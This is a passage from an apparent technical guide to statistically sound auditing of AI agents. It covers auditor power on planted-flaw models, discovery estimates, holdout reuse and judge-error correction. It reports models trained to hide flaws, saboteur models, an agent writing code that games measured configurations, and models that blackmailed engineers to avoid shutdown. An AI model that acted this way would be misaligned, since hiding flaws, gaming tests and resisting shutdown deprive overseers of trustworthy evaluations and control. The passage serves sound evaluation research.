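The theorem doesn't give the required budget. If the agent's only failure mode covers 1% of requests, an auditor who samples at random has a 67% chance of missing it in 40 rollouts, even though that strategy is consistent. Nobody has shown consistency for a language-model auditor that writes whatever scenario seems promising. In practice, the company has to choose the budget $m$ by judgment. Zhou and colleagues suggest a larger budget for high-risk uses or, if the aim is to protect typical users, the number of cases a typical user would try.

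### Flawed systems that pass

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85% accuracy. In the flawed versions of the system, accuracy was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77% in chemistry, depending on how serious the flaw was, and 85% or higher in biology and physics. Each audit had a budget of 40 and could use up to 250 questions, and the researchers repeated each setting 100 times.

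The adaptive auditor didn't know which subject a question belonged to. After every answer, it retrained small neural networks to predict from the text of questions which ones the system would get wrong. It found the flaws much more often than two strategies fixed in advance. One of these sampled evenly from known groups, and the other used 30 extra questions to learn where to look. Combining predicted bets with the changepoint method gave the highest power. An auditor who already knew where the flaw was could prove it with as few as 15 to 25 questions.

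The fixed strategies often passed the flawed systems. Zhou and colleagues note that these verdicts are mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those particular audits, but that a reader could easily take them as evidence of robustness. No method reported a flaw in a system that had none, though the stronger auditors took longer to pass such a system because they kept choosing the questions on which it did worst.

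These results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The failure mode, chemistry, made up 42% of the questions, far more than the experiment's 5% minimum. In the sound version, every question had at least an 85% chance of a correct answer, so the experiment couldn't produce the false alarm that arises when an auditor handpicks the hardest cases from a group that is fine on average.

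The second experiment used a real system in which a language model extracts details of patients' housing, substance use and other circumstances from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The model agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the threshold of 83%. The adaptive auditor again had no category labels, but it learned to sample the weak categories more often, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between how often it sampled a category and the model's accuracy there. The same combination of bets had the highest power and needed the fewest annotated notes.

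### How often real auditors find a planted flaw

Zhou and colleagues leave measuring auditor quality to future work. The most direct method is to give the auditor models with known flaws. The share of flaws it finds estimates its *power*. If the company trains 20 copies of its office agent, each with a different flaw, and a frozen audit procedure finds 14 of the flaws, the estimated power is 70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%.

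This number determines how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its agent has a serious flaw, and the auditor never raises false alarms. After a clean audit by an auditor with 70% power, the probability of a flaw is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.3}{0.2 \times 0.3 + 0.8} \approx 7\%$$

With 35% power, it would still be about 14%.

In one such test in 2025, an Anthropic auditing agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal, which was to do whatever it believed the scoring models used in its training would reward. A single run identified the goal 13% of the time. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Four independent runs would reach 43% if someone could always recognize the right answer among them, so the gain from many runs was smaller than independence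 would give. This suggests that the runs tended to make the same mistakes or that combining the findings lost some correct ones. Another agent held hundreds of probing conversations and brought out seven of ten implanted behaviors, but a person had to find them in the transcripts.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested auditors on a much larger set of 56 models. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run, it named ten possible behaviors, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

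With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, in which a second model wrote many varied text openings for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Summaries of transcripts from Petri lowered the success rate to 30.9%. Auditors who read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of these auditors used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. So a company that adds a tool to its audit should measure the power again.

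Detection rates differ widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. The basic auditor found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in only 17. With the Petri summaries, the numbers were 37 and 41. For one group of models that were biased against AI regulation, the basic auditor succeeded in one run out of 16, while the best tools succeeded in 15. An evaluator should therefore report power for each kind of flaw. An auditor that finds 94% of one kind and 6% of another averages 50%, but a passed audit gives much stronger assurance about the first kind than the second.

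The highest success rate comes from the smallest test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated agent used Anthropic's regular pre-release audit methods. The pair identified all three models that had been trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. With so few models, the 95% lower bound on power is only 37%, and the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 78%. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did.

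A test of an auditor should include harmless models, as Treutlein and colleagues did, because in a real audit nobody knows whether there is anything to find. An auditor who knows that every model has a flaw will keep looking until something turns up, and an auditor with ten guesses can name something for any model. The test should also use the same budget, tools and reporting rules as the real audit.

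### Why planted flaws may be easier to find

The power measured on planted flaws carries over to natural ones only if the two are about equally hard to find. Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they are. They created each flaw by brief training on one narrow behavior, and earlier research suggests that such training changes a small, easily readable part of a model. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may be spread more widely. It may also be harder to describe in a sentence, and so harder for an auditor to guess.

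Their own results show how much the method of planting a behavior matters. They taught some models a behavior with documents describing it and others with example conversations. They then trained all the models not to confess, either on corrected answers alone or with the confessions included as bad examples. Averaged over all the tools, auditors succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest combination, documents with corrected answers alone, and 22.2% on the hardest, conversations with bad examples. The tool that worked best overall hardly helped on the hardest combination. Both combinations used the same list of behaviors, so an evaluator could more than double an auditor's apparent power just by choosing the easier training method.

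An auditor's success also depends heavily on how readily the model talks about its flaw. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an experiment with 163 models that had planted biases. When auditors could only converse with a model, they were more successful the more often it stated its bias (rank correlation 0.79). Testing an auditor on models that readily state their biases will therefore overstate its ability.

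Planted flaws aren't always easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models to deny the behavior, and accidental flaws wouldn't come with such training. They also mention an earlier exercise in which human teams that could only converse with the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming. Since nobody knows which training method best imitates natural flaws, they recommend testing auditors on many kinds. For a release decision, the company should rely on the power against the hardest plausible kind of flaw. If power is 51% on one set and 22% on another, a clean audit lowers a 20% suspicion to 11% using the first figure and 16% using the second.

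### The chance that the next rollout reveals something new

Planted flaws show what an auditor can find in other models. The log of the auditor's search gives some information about which flaws remain unfound in the audited model. Software testers face the same question in *fuzzing*, where a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a company whose fuzzer helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not define how much fuzzing was enough, and individual testers mostly decided from experience.

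Böhme borrowed a solution from ecology. A biologist who catches insects in a rainforest can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a new species. The *Good–Turing estimate* of this chance is

$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of insects caught so far and $f_1$ is the number of species caught exactly once. Suppose the office agent goes through 500 random rollouts, and 12 types of failure appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next rollout reveals a new type of failure is $12/500 = 2.4\%$.

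This works because the rollouts are independent draws from one distribution, so any of the 500 was equally likely to come last. A rollout that came last would have revealed a new type only if no other rollout showed that type, which is true of 12 of them. So 12 in 500 is a fair estimate of how often a last rollout reveals a new type.

The estimate is quite uncertain. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution. With probability at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

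$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}$$

For 500 rollouts and 95% confidence, this is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take about 257,000 rollouts. The guarantee is very cautious. If five other types appeared exactly twice, the usual large-sample approximation gives an interval of about 0.6% to 4.2%.

The same counts can help auditors decide how many more rollouts to run. A standard estimate of the number of undiscovered types is $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_2$ is the number of types seen exactly twice. Here that is about 14, which is best read as a lower bound. Based on this estimate, another 500 rollouts would reveal about eight new types, and the chance of a new type on the next rollout would then be about 1%. Ecologists advise against extrapolating beyond twice the original sample.

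The result depends on what counts as a type. If the judge treats a manager's deadline and a manager's impatience as different types, more types will be seen only once and the estimate will rise. Several new types can also appear at once. Lee and Böhme (2025) give an example from fuzzing in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, in which the hundredth input reaches a large unexplored part of a program. The number of code elements seen exactly once jumps to 1,021, and the usual formula gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the inputs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. If the office agent's 12 rare failure types all occurred in four rollouts, the corresponding estimate would be 0.8% instead of 2.4%.

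If the audit found no failures, no failure type appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero, which is useless. Böhme instead counts kinds of behavior. A new failure would also be a new kind of behavior, so the chance of any new behavior is an upper limit on the chance of a new failure. For the office agent, the kinds could be different sequences of tool calls. If 40 sequences appeared exactly once in 500 clean rollouts, the estimated limit would be 8%. But if the rollouts are independent, the rule of three gives a tighter limit of 0.6%. Discovery estimates are more useful once the auditor has found some failures and wants to know how much variety remains.

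They also cover only what the tester can generate and recognize. Böhme describes the result as the chance that an attacker with a similar or weaker tool will find something the tester missed.

### How adaptive search distorts the estimate

An adaptive auditor breaks the assumption that the order of rollouts doesn't matter. Suppose the auditor runs 380 random rollouts and sees 12 failure types once each, which gives an estimate of 12/380, or 3.2%. The auditor then writes ten variations of each failure, and every type recurs. No type now has a count of one, so the estimate falls to zero, even though the 120 extra rollouts taught the auditor nothing about undiscovered types. An auditor who avoids every type already found makes the estimate too high, because types that would have recurred stay at a count of one.

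Fuzzing provides the best evidence on the size of these errors, since many fuzzers also adapt to earlier results by keeping inputs that reach new code and generating variations of them. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) ran such a fuzzer on six programs, ten times each for 100 hours, and estimated how many execution paths it could eventually discover. After one minute, the average estimate ranged from 90% too low for one program to about seven times too high for another. The average error fell below 10% after 12 hours on four of the programs and after 48 hours on the other two.

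The reference values were estimates made at 100 hours, so the later errors may be larger than they appear. The fuzzer had found about 7,700 paths in one program by then, and a total of about 10,800 when Böhme let it run for 800 hours. In another program, discoveries seemed to level off during the first 18 hours, and then the number of paths rose sharply. An auditor may see a similar jump when one successful trick exposes a new class of failures.

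Estimates of the discovery probability tend to err in the dangerous direction, by being too low. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for random testing systematically and substantially understate the risk in adaptive campaigns, because an adaptive fuzzer gets better at finding any given error as it learns. A tester who stops once the estimate falls below an agreed limit may therefore stop when the campaign needs to be orders of magnitude longer.

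Corrections exist, but they are not yet reliable. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators meant for adaptive fuzzing in 24-hour campaigns on eight programs. One gave estimates that were too low by a factor of at least 100 on every program and about 2,600 on average. The other two, including their own, were typically too high, by factors of about 70 and 33. Overestimating is the safer error because it favors more testing.

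The bias should fade as an adaptive search runs out of new things to learn, but nobody knows how to tell when that has happened. One proposal is to wait until the number of types seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test this rule by comparing adaptive fuzzers with random ones and checking the estimates on artificial programs where the right answer is known. They note that the bias might instead level off or grow again during a campaign. Most audits of language models involve hundreds of rollouts, whereas fuzzers run millions of inputs, so an audit will usually end in the early period when the estimates are worst.

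As with failure rates, an evaluator can avoid the problem by estimating the discovery probability from a separate sample. After the search, the evaluator freezes the list of known failure types and the rule for deciding whether a failure is new. A generator that doesn't depend on the search results then produces, say, 200 fresh scenarios. If three of the 200 rollouts show a type that isn't on the list, the estimated chance of a new type per rollout is 1.5%, with an ordinary 95% interval of about 0.3% to 4.3%.

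## Reusing a scenario set across model versions

The company will want to test every new version of its office agent and, because good scenarios are expensive, may want to reuse one hidden set for each release. As the example of the six repaired failures showed, a set becomes a less reliable test once developers respond to its results. Keeping the scenarios secret doesn't fully prevent this, because the scores alone carry information about them.

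In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst looking for patterns in pure noise. The data had 10,000 random variables and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and a *holdout* of another 10,000, kept apart to give an unbiased measurement. The analyst selected the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard deviation from zero in both. A simple classifier built from 500 of these variables scored over 63% on the holdout.

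Each variable's correlation with the label on the holdout was only about 0.015 and arose by chance. But the analyst had kept only the variables whose chance correlations were consistent, and the small correlations of 500 variables added up. A developer who tries hundreds of small changes to the office agent's instructions and keeps each one that lowers the hidden failure count can produce the same kind of false improvement without reading a hidden scenario.

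### How many questions a test set can answer

*Adaptive data analysis* is the study of which conclusions remain valid when an analyst chooses each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The easy case is the one without adaptation. Suppose the company wants to estimate the failure rates of $k$ versions of the agent, all to within $\tau$, with a total error probability of $\delta$. If it fixes all the versions before seeing any results, a standard bound gives a sufficient number of scenarios:

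$$n = \frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\tau^2}$$

A margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 scenarios for one version, about 1,660 for 100 versions and 2,580 for 10,000. The required size grows only with the logarithm of $k$, the number of versions.

When each version responds to earlier results, the scenario set may need to be much larger. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) pointed out that if the evaluator reports plain averages, the set may have to grow in proportion to the number of questions, $k$, which is no better than using fresh scenarios every time. They proved that adding a little random noise to each answer reduces the growth to roughly the square root of $k$. Going from 100 adaptive questions to 10,000 then takes about ten times as many scenarios, compared with 1.6 times as many for questions fixed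 in advance.

Noise helps by providing *differential privacy*, which means that replacing any single scenario would barely change the probability of any answer. Developers can still learn the agent's overall failure rate, but very little about which scenarios are in the set, and they would need that information to overfit.

These results cover the worst case, a developer who does everything possible to overfit. The number of scenarios required also depends on how often developers change the agent in response to results. If they ask all their questions in $r$ batches and change the agent only between batches, the required number grows with $r$ times the logarithm of $k$. Twenty tests of one release therefore require far fewer scenarios than twenty tests with a change to the agent after each.

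### The reusable holdout

In their paper on holdout reuse, Dwork and colleagues turned this theory into an algorithm called *Thresholdout*. It needs an open set, which developers may study freely, and a hidden set. Each time the developers ask for a failure rate, the algorithm does the following.

1. It calculates the failure rate on both sets.
2. It compares the difference between the two rates with a threshold, such as four percentage points, after adding random noise to the threshold.
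3. If the difference is below the threshold, it reports the rate on the open set. The developers learn only that the hidden set roughly agrees.
4. If the difference is above the threshold, it reports the hidden rate with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

With high probability, every answer Thresholdout gives is within the chosen tolerance of the true rate until the budget runs out. Only disagreements between the sets use up the budget, because agreement reveals almost nothing, so the number of questions can be exponentially large in the size of the hidden set. When the simulated analyst used Thresholdout, the overfitting disappeared, and in a second simulation with 20 useful variables the analyst still found a good classifier.

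The guarantee requires too many hidden scenarios to use directly. By the formula in the proof, answering 100 questions to within five points, with a budget of ten disagreements, would take about 55 million hidden scenarios, while a fresh set for every question would take about 166,000 in total. The simulations used parameters well below those the proof requires. An evaluator can still borrow the design by letting developers work on open scenarios and reporting detailed results from the hidden set only when the two sets' results disagree.

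### The Ladder

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studies machine learning competitions, such as those on Kaggle, where teams submit many models and see each one's score on a hidden test set. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, which is easier than scoring every submission accurately. The paper gives an algorithm for this easier problem, which can be applied to failure rates.

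1. The evaluator chooses a step size, such as two percentage points.
2. For each new submission, the evaluator calculates the failure rate on the hidden set.
3. If this rate beats the current record by more than the step, the evaluator publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step, as the new record.
4. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the old record.

If the record is 12% and the step is two points, a version that fails on 11% of the scenarios is still reported as 12%, while a version that fails on 8.3% lowers the record to 8%. There can be at most about 50 new records, however many versions the developers submit. The developers therefore can't exploit small fluctuations in the score.

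The error in the published record is at most of order $(\log k / n)^{1/3}$ for $k$ submissions and $n$ test items. Under Kaggle's mechanism, which limited the rate of submissions and the precision of scores, the error could grow with the square root of $k$. Blum and Hardt attacked both leaderboards with submissions designed to create bias. Kaggle's quickly became inaccurate, while theirs showed only a small bias. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later improved the rate with a randomized version.

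The worst-case guarantee is still loose. Even with the best step size, the formula allows an error of about 18 percentage points for 50 submissions and 5,000 items. The guarantee is looser when several teams share a test set. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so five product teams with separate records could need about five times as many scenarios.

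The Ladder also never reports a decline, which is a drawback for safety testing. If a new version of the office agent fails twice as often as the last one, the developers see the previous best score again. The company needs another check for versions that have become worse.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

In 2015, Dwork and colleagues cited Kaggle competitions as clear evidence that reusing a test set leads to overfitting. Larger studies have since found less evidence of this. In 2019, Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored 3–15% lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11–14% lower on the new ImageNet, but their ranking barely changed, so differences between the old and new images probably explain most of the drop. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred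 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models to compare choosing among 30 random training settings by score on a separate validation set with choosing by score on the test set. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.0 to 1.6 points on a small language benchmark. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods chose the same settings. On each of the five benchmarks, the same model ranked first under both methods, and the only changes in rank were two swaps between models of almost equal accuracy.

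Random search is a mild test, as Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge, because it doesn't use earlier results to decide what to try next. Their experiments also cover only single searches, whereas a company may reuse a safety set for years. And a one-point error matters much more at a 1% failure rate than at 85% accuracy. If a company tests 30 versions that each have a true failure rate of 1%, and their results on 1,000 scenarios are independent, the lowest measured failure rate will average about 0.4%.

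Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest that ordinary development overfits so little because successful strategies are easy to describe. There are few short descriptions, so a short one can contain little information about the quirks of a test set. They had research agents built on Claude develop models for eight machine learning tasks while checking scores on a validation set. A fresh agent then received only the training data and a description of the strategy in at most 32 tokens. Its result was within 5% of the original, or better, at 38 of 41 checkpoints.

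They also deliberately made the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximize the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. In each of these 38 cases, fresh agents working from 128-token descriptions failed to reproduce the advantage. They also failed in 6 of the other 64.

A safety team could try a similar check. If the developers say they fixed the office agent by making it confirm every deletion with the user, someone else can add that rule to the old version and test that version. If the improvement doesn't reappear, it may have come from details that fit only the tested scenarios.

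### Counting the possible histories

The same idea gives a usable bound. If the developers' feedback from the hidden set can take only $M$ different forms, at most $M$ different versions can come out of the process, however clever the developers are. The evaluator can treat these as $M$ versions fixed in advance and use the earlier formula, which gives a margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

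Bertran and colleagues apply this to a version of the Ladder that returns a single bit indicating whether a submission beat the best one so far. In their example, the set has 5,000 items and the process ends after 50 submissions or seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so it has only one possible history and a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. The seventh improvement has about 14 million possible histories, since the six improvements after the first can fall anywhere among the 49 later submissions. Its margin is only about twice as large, at 4.7 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of histories. On all eight tasks, the research agents did as well or slightly better on untouched data when they saw one bit instead of a full score.

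These margins are too wide to measure failure rates near 1%. If the seventh improvement had a measured failure rate of 1%, the true rate could be as high as 5.7%. Bertran and colleagues also use a tighter formula for pass-or-fail results, which narrows the range to about 0.3% to 2.2%, but the true rate could still be above 1%.

The counting argument works much better for a simple release gate. Suppose a version passes if it has no failures on the hidden set, and the developers learn only whether it passed. They may submit up to ten versions, and the company retires the set at the first pass. They can then only ever reach the tenth submission by one history, nine rejections in a row, so the ten versions are in effect fixed in advance. A version that fails at least 1% of the time passes $n$ random scenarios with probability at most $0.99^n$. To keep the chance of wrongly passing any of the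 ten below 5%, the company needs

$$10 \times 0.99^n \le 0.05$$

which gives 528 scenarios. That is less than twice the 299 needed for a single use. If the company told the developers the exact number of failures each time, the same argument would require about 8,400 scenarios, more than ten fresh sets of 528.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, extend the argument to AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep the changes that improve a benchmark score. Their method, REUSE, returns only the decision to accept or reject a change. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison with the current system gets an error allowance of

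$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the total allowance for the whole process. The binomial coefficient and the powers of $K$ count the possible histories and the candidates. The remaining factors spread the allowance over an unlimited number of rounds.

The amount of evidence required grows large. Suppose the company tests one candidate per round with a total allowance of 5%, and by the tenth round it has accepted three changes. If half of each allowance goes to the accept-or-reject test, the candidate would have to win all 23 of 23 scenarios on which it and the current version disagree. An ordinary 5% test would accept it after five wins out of five.

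Sun and colleagues tested the method on a language model that spent 200 rounds improving a classifier, with the same 2,000 evaluation examples throughout. Accepting whichever candidate scored best led to 75 false improvements in 30 runs, or 19% of all accepted changes. REUSE accepted none, and its final classifiers gained nearly as much, 7.02 percentage points compared with 7.04. A simpler correction that ignores adaptation also accepted no false improvements, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the errors came from adaptation. But the simpler method gained only 2.35 points, probably because it divided its error allowance evenly over 1,600 possible comparisons, while REUSE allows more in the early rounds.

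### Reports with many scores

The Ladder works because the record on a single score can be broken only a limited number of times. Safety reports usually contain many scores, and a version can be the best on some without being the best overall. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies what happens when users can combine $d$ criteria with any weights and ask for the best result so far.

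Suppose the first of three versions has a failure rate of 10% on one criterion and 90% on another, the second has 40% on both, and the third has 90% on the first criterion and 10% on the second. The second version beats the first by ten points if the criteria have equal weight, and the third beats both if all the weight is on the second criterion. Each version sets a record under some weighting, so each adds to what the developers can learn about the hidden set. The number of versions that can set such records grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

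The required test size therefore has a *phase transition* as the number of criteria increases. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions $k$, as it does for a single score. Once the number of criteria reaches a constant multiple of $\log k$, the required size grows with the square root of $k$, and reporting only the best result no longer offers protection. This holds even if the evaluator reveals only which version is best, not its score.

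Allouah and Duchi then attacked four language model benchmarks with five to ten criteria each. The attacker submitted thousands of random rules for sending each question to one of two models, kept the rules that the feedback favored, and combined them by majority vote. In one condition, the leaderboard showed only new records in the overall score. In the other, it showed a submission's score on every criterion unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all criteria and better on at least one. A *false winner* is a final combination that ranked first among the real models on the reused questions but not on held-out ones.

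| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% |
| LiveBench | 76% | 88% |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% |

The attack used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on each of the other benchmarks, far more than a company would make in normal development. It shows that the weakness exists, but Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary developers encounter it.

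Safety reports are probably more exposed than ordinary leaderboards, although nobody has tested this. A report with dozens of scored dimensions has far more criteria than the logarithm of any realistic number of releases (the logarithm of 100 is 4.6), but the constant in the theorem is unknown. Developers who see every dimension for every version also get more information than the attacker did. The danger is smaller if people compare versions on one dimension at a time. With steps of five points, a single score allows at most 21 records, and 30 separate scores allow 601. This increase is large, but it is proportional to the number of scores rather than exponential.

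A company could reduce the exposure by choosing beforehand the few criteria that will determine whether a model is released. Developers would then get a single verdict from the hidden set, based on those criteria, and the full table of scores only for the open set.

### Training on the failures that the test found

Developers can fit a new version to the way the test is built, as well as to chance features of one sample of scenarios. Suppose every hidden scenario marks protected messages with a "legal hold" label, and the developers train the agent never to delete anything with that label. The agent will pass the old scenarios and any number of new ones from the same generator, but it may still delete protected messages when the legal department announces the hold in an email.

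Language models find such shortcuts without being told to cheat. In *Gaming Without an Attacker* (Gallego, 2026), three models repeatedly rewrote programs for graphics chips, and the search kept each version that ran faster on a few measured configurations. Of 53 final programs with a clear speedup, 16 did not keep it on a configuration that the search had never measured. Nine of the 16 had special code or tuning for the measured configurations. One program ran 8.1 times as fast as the original in the test but 10% slower than the original outside it. Two of the 16 failures were harmless because the hardware left no room for a speedup.

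Some task descriptions had accidentally disclosed the hidden configuration, and several winning programs contained a branch written specifically for it and passed the final check. When Gallego removed the disclosure and repeated the search, those branches disappeared. Secrecy doesn't help if the hidden value comes from a short, well-known list, because a model can cover the whole list. Hidden safety scenarios should therefore differ from the open ones in ways that are hard to list, such as how a request arises, and not only in names or departments.

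Anthropic met a related problem in alignment training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that puts models in fictional dilemmas, where some had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the score on that test but not on separate audits. Such training lowered the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, or to 3% if the example responses included ethical reasoning, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Training on 3 million tokens in which the model advises users on their own dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like data.

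Anthropic eventually chose training data less like the test. skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why* quotes Anthropic as saying that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test, whereas Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time. Anthropic adds that other behaviors in its automated assessment kept improving too, which is better evidence than the perfect score. A test on which every new model scores perfectly can no longer show which of them is safer. Automated training will make checks outside the test more important. In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, AI agents worked on ten alignment failures, and Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

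Statistical overfitting and training on test-like cases call for different checks.

| What happened to the new version | Old hidden scenarios | Fresh scenarios, same generator | Separately designed test |
|---|---|---|---|
| It really improved | Few failures | Few failures | Few failures |
| It fits the particular old scenarios | Few failures | Many failures | Many failures |
| It fits the generator's kind of scenario | Few failures | Few failures | Many failures |

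### A procedure for reuse

The company can divide its material into an open set for development, a hidden gate set for release decisions and a sealed set for occasional independent checks. Before developing the next version, it should decide how many times it may use the gate set and what the developers will learn each time.

The log should record every use of the scenario set, meaning any time a result reaches someone who can influence the agent. This includes results for versions the company never released, reruns after a repair and scores a colleague mentions in conversation. Each entry should list the version, the exact feedback and who received it. Teams that share the set should count their uses against one budget.

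"Pass" or "fail" is usually enough feedback from the gate set. Developers who need to know why a version failed can investigate with the open set. If versions that do well on the open set keep failing the gate set, the open set probably lacks some kind of scenario, and the auditor should search for it independently instead of copying the hidden failures. The company should check that documentation for the developers doesn't describe the hidden scenarios.

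**Evaluators should retire scenarios by a fixed rule.** In the example with 528 scenarios, the whole gate set retires after the first pass or the tenth rejection. An individual scenario has to leave as soon as a developer reads it, its transcript enters the training data, or it becomes public, and close variations of it should leave too. Reading a failure also gives a developer much more feedback than a rejection does, so the calculation for the rest of the set no longer holds and replacing the whole set is safest. Retired scenarios can join the open set, where a failure still shows that an old problem has returned, but a clean result no longer gives an upper bound on the failure rate.

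The company should keep a **sealed set** of scenarios, built by people who don't work on the agent and opened only for major releases. Half should come from the same source as the gate set, and half from a different generator or team. If the released version had no failures on 528 gate scenarios but six on 528 fresh ones from the same source, the gate set has probably worn out. If the version were independent of both sets, the chance of all six failures falling in the fresh one would be only 1 in 64. If the failures occur only in the separately designed half, the developers have probably trained the agent on one kind of scenario, although that half may also be harder. Running an older version on that half helps to distinguish these explanations. Once the developers have seen the results, the company needs a new sealed set for the next major release.

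## Checking the judge, the dependence between runs and the model's awareness of testing

Even a fresh, sealed set of scenarios gives the wrong failure rate if the judge misreads the transcripts. The interval around that rate may also be too narrow because several scores come from the same scenario, or centered on the wrong value because the agent behaves better when it suspects a test. Standard formulas don't account for these problems, so the evaluator has to check for them separately.

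### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator can use the earlier formula for judge errors in attack success rates in reverse, to recover the true rate from the measured one. The TPR in that formula is the judge's *sensitivity* (Se), and the FPR is one minus its *specificity* (Sp), the share of clean rollouts that it passes. If $\theta$ is the true failure rate and $p$ is the share of rollouts that the judge flags on average, the formula becomes

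$$p = \text{Se}\cdot\theta + (1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta)$$

Solving it for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + \text{Sp} - 1}{\text{Se} + \text{Sp} - 1}$$

Suppose the judge flags 8% of the office agent's rollouts and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The true failure rate is then about $0.03/0.85 = 3.5\%$. In 1,000 rollouts, the judge would catch about 32 of the 35 real failures and also flag about 48 clean rollouts. So 60% of its flags would be false alarms, even though it classifies about 95% of rollouts correctly.

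The company has to estimate the sensitivity and specificity from transcripts that people have labeled, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, carry this uncertainty into the interval. With $n$ judged rollouts, $m_0$ labeled clean transcripts and $m_1$ labeled failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{m_1}\right]$$

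With 1,000 rollouts and 100 labeled transcripts of each kind, an evaluator who treated the judge's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as exact would report an interval of 1.6% to 5.5%. Including the calibration terms and Lee and colleagues' small-sample adjustments widens the interval to between zero and about 8%. Nearly all the extra width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, because 965 of the 1,000 rollouts are clean and a small change in the false alarm rate therefore changes the estimate substantially. Additional labels should go mostly to clean transcripts.

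When failures are rare, it can be better to have people label a random sample and ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches for the same number of human labels, assuming that the judge can score unlimited transcripts. By their formula, a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity gives the more precise estimate only if the failure rate is between about 6% and 94%. With 99% for both, the lower limit is about 1%. Roughly, the judge's false alarm rate has to be lower than the failure rate for the judge to improve precision.

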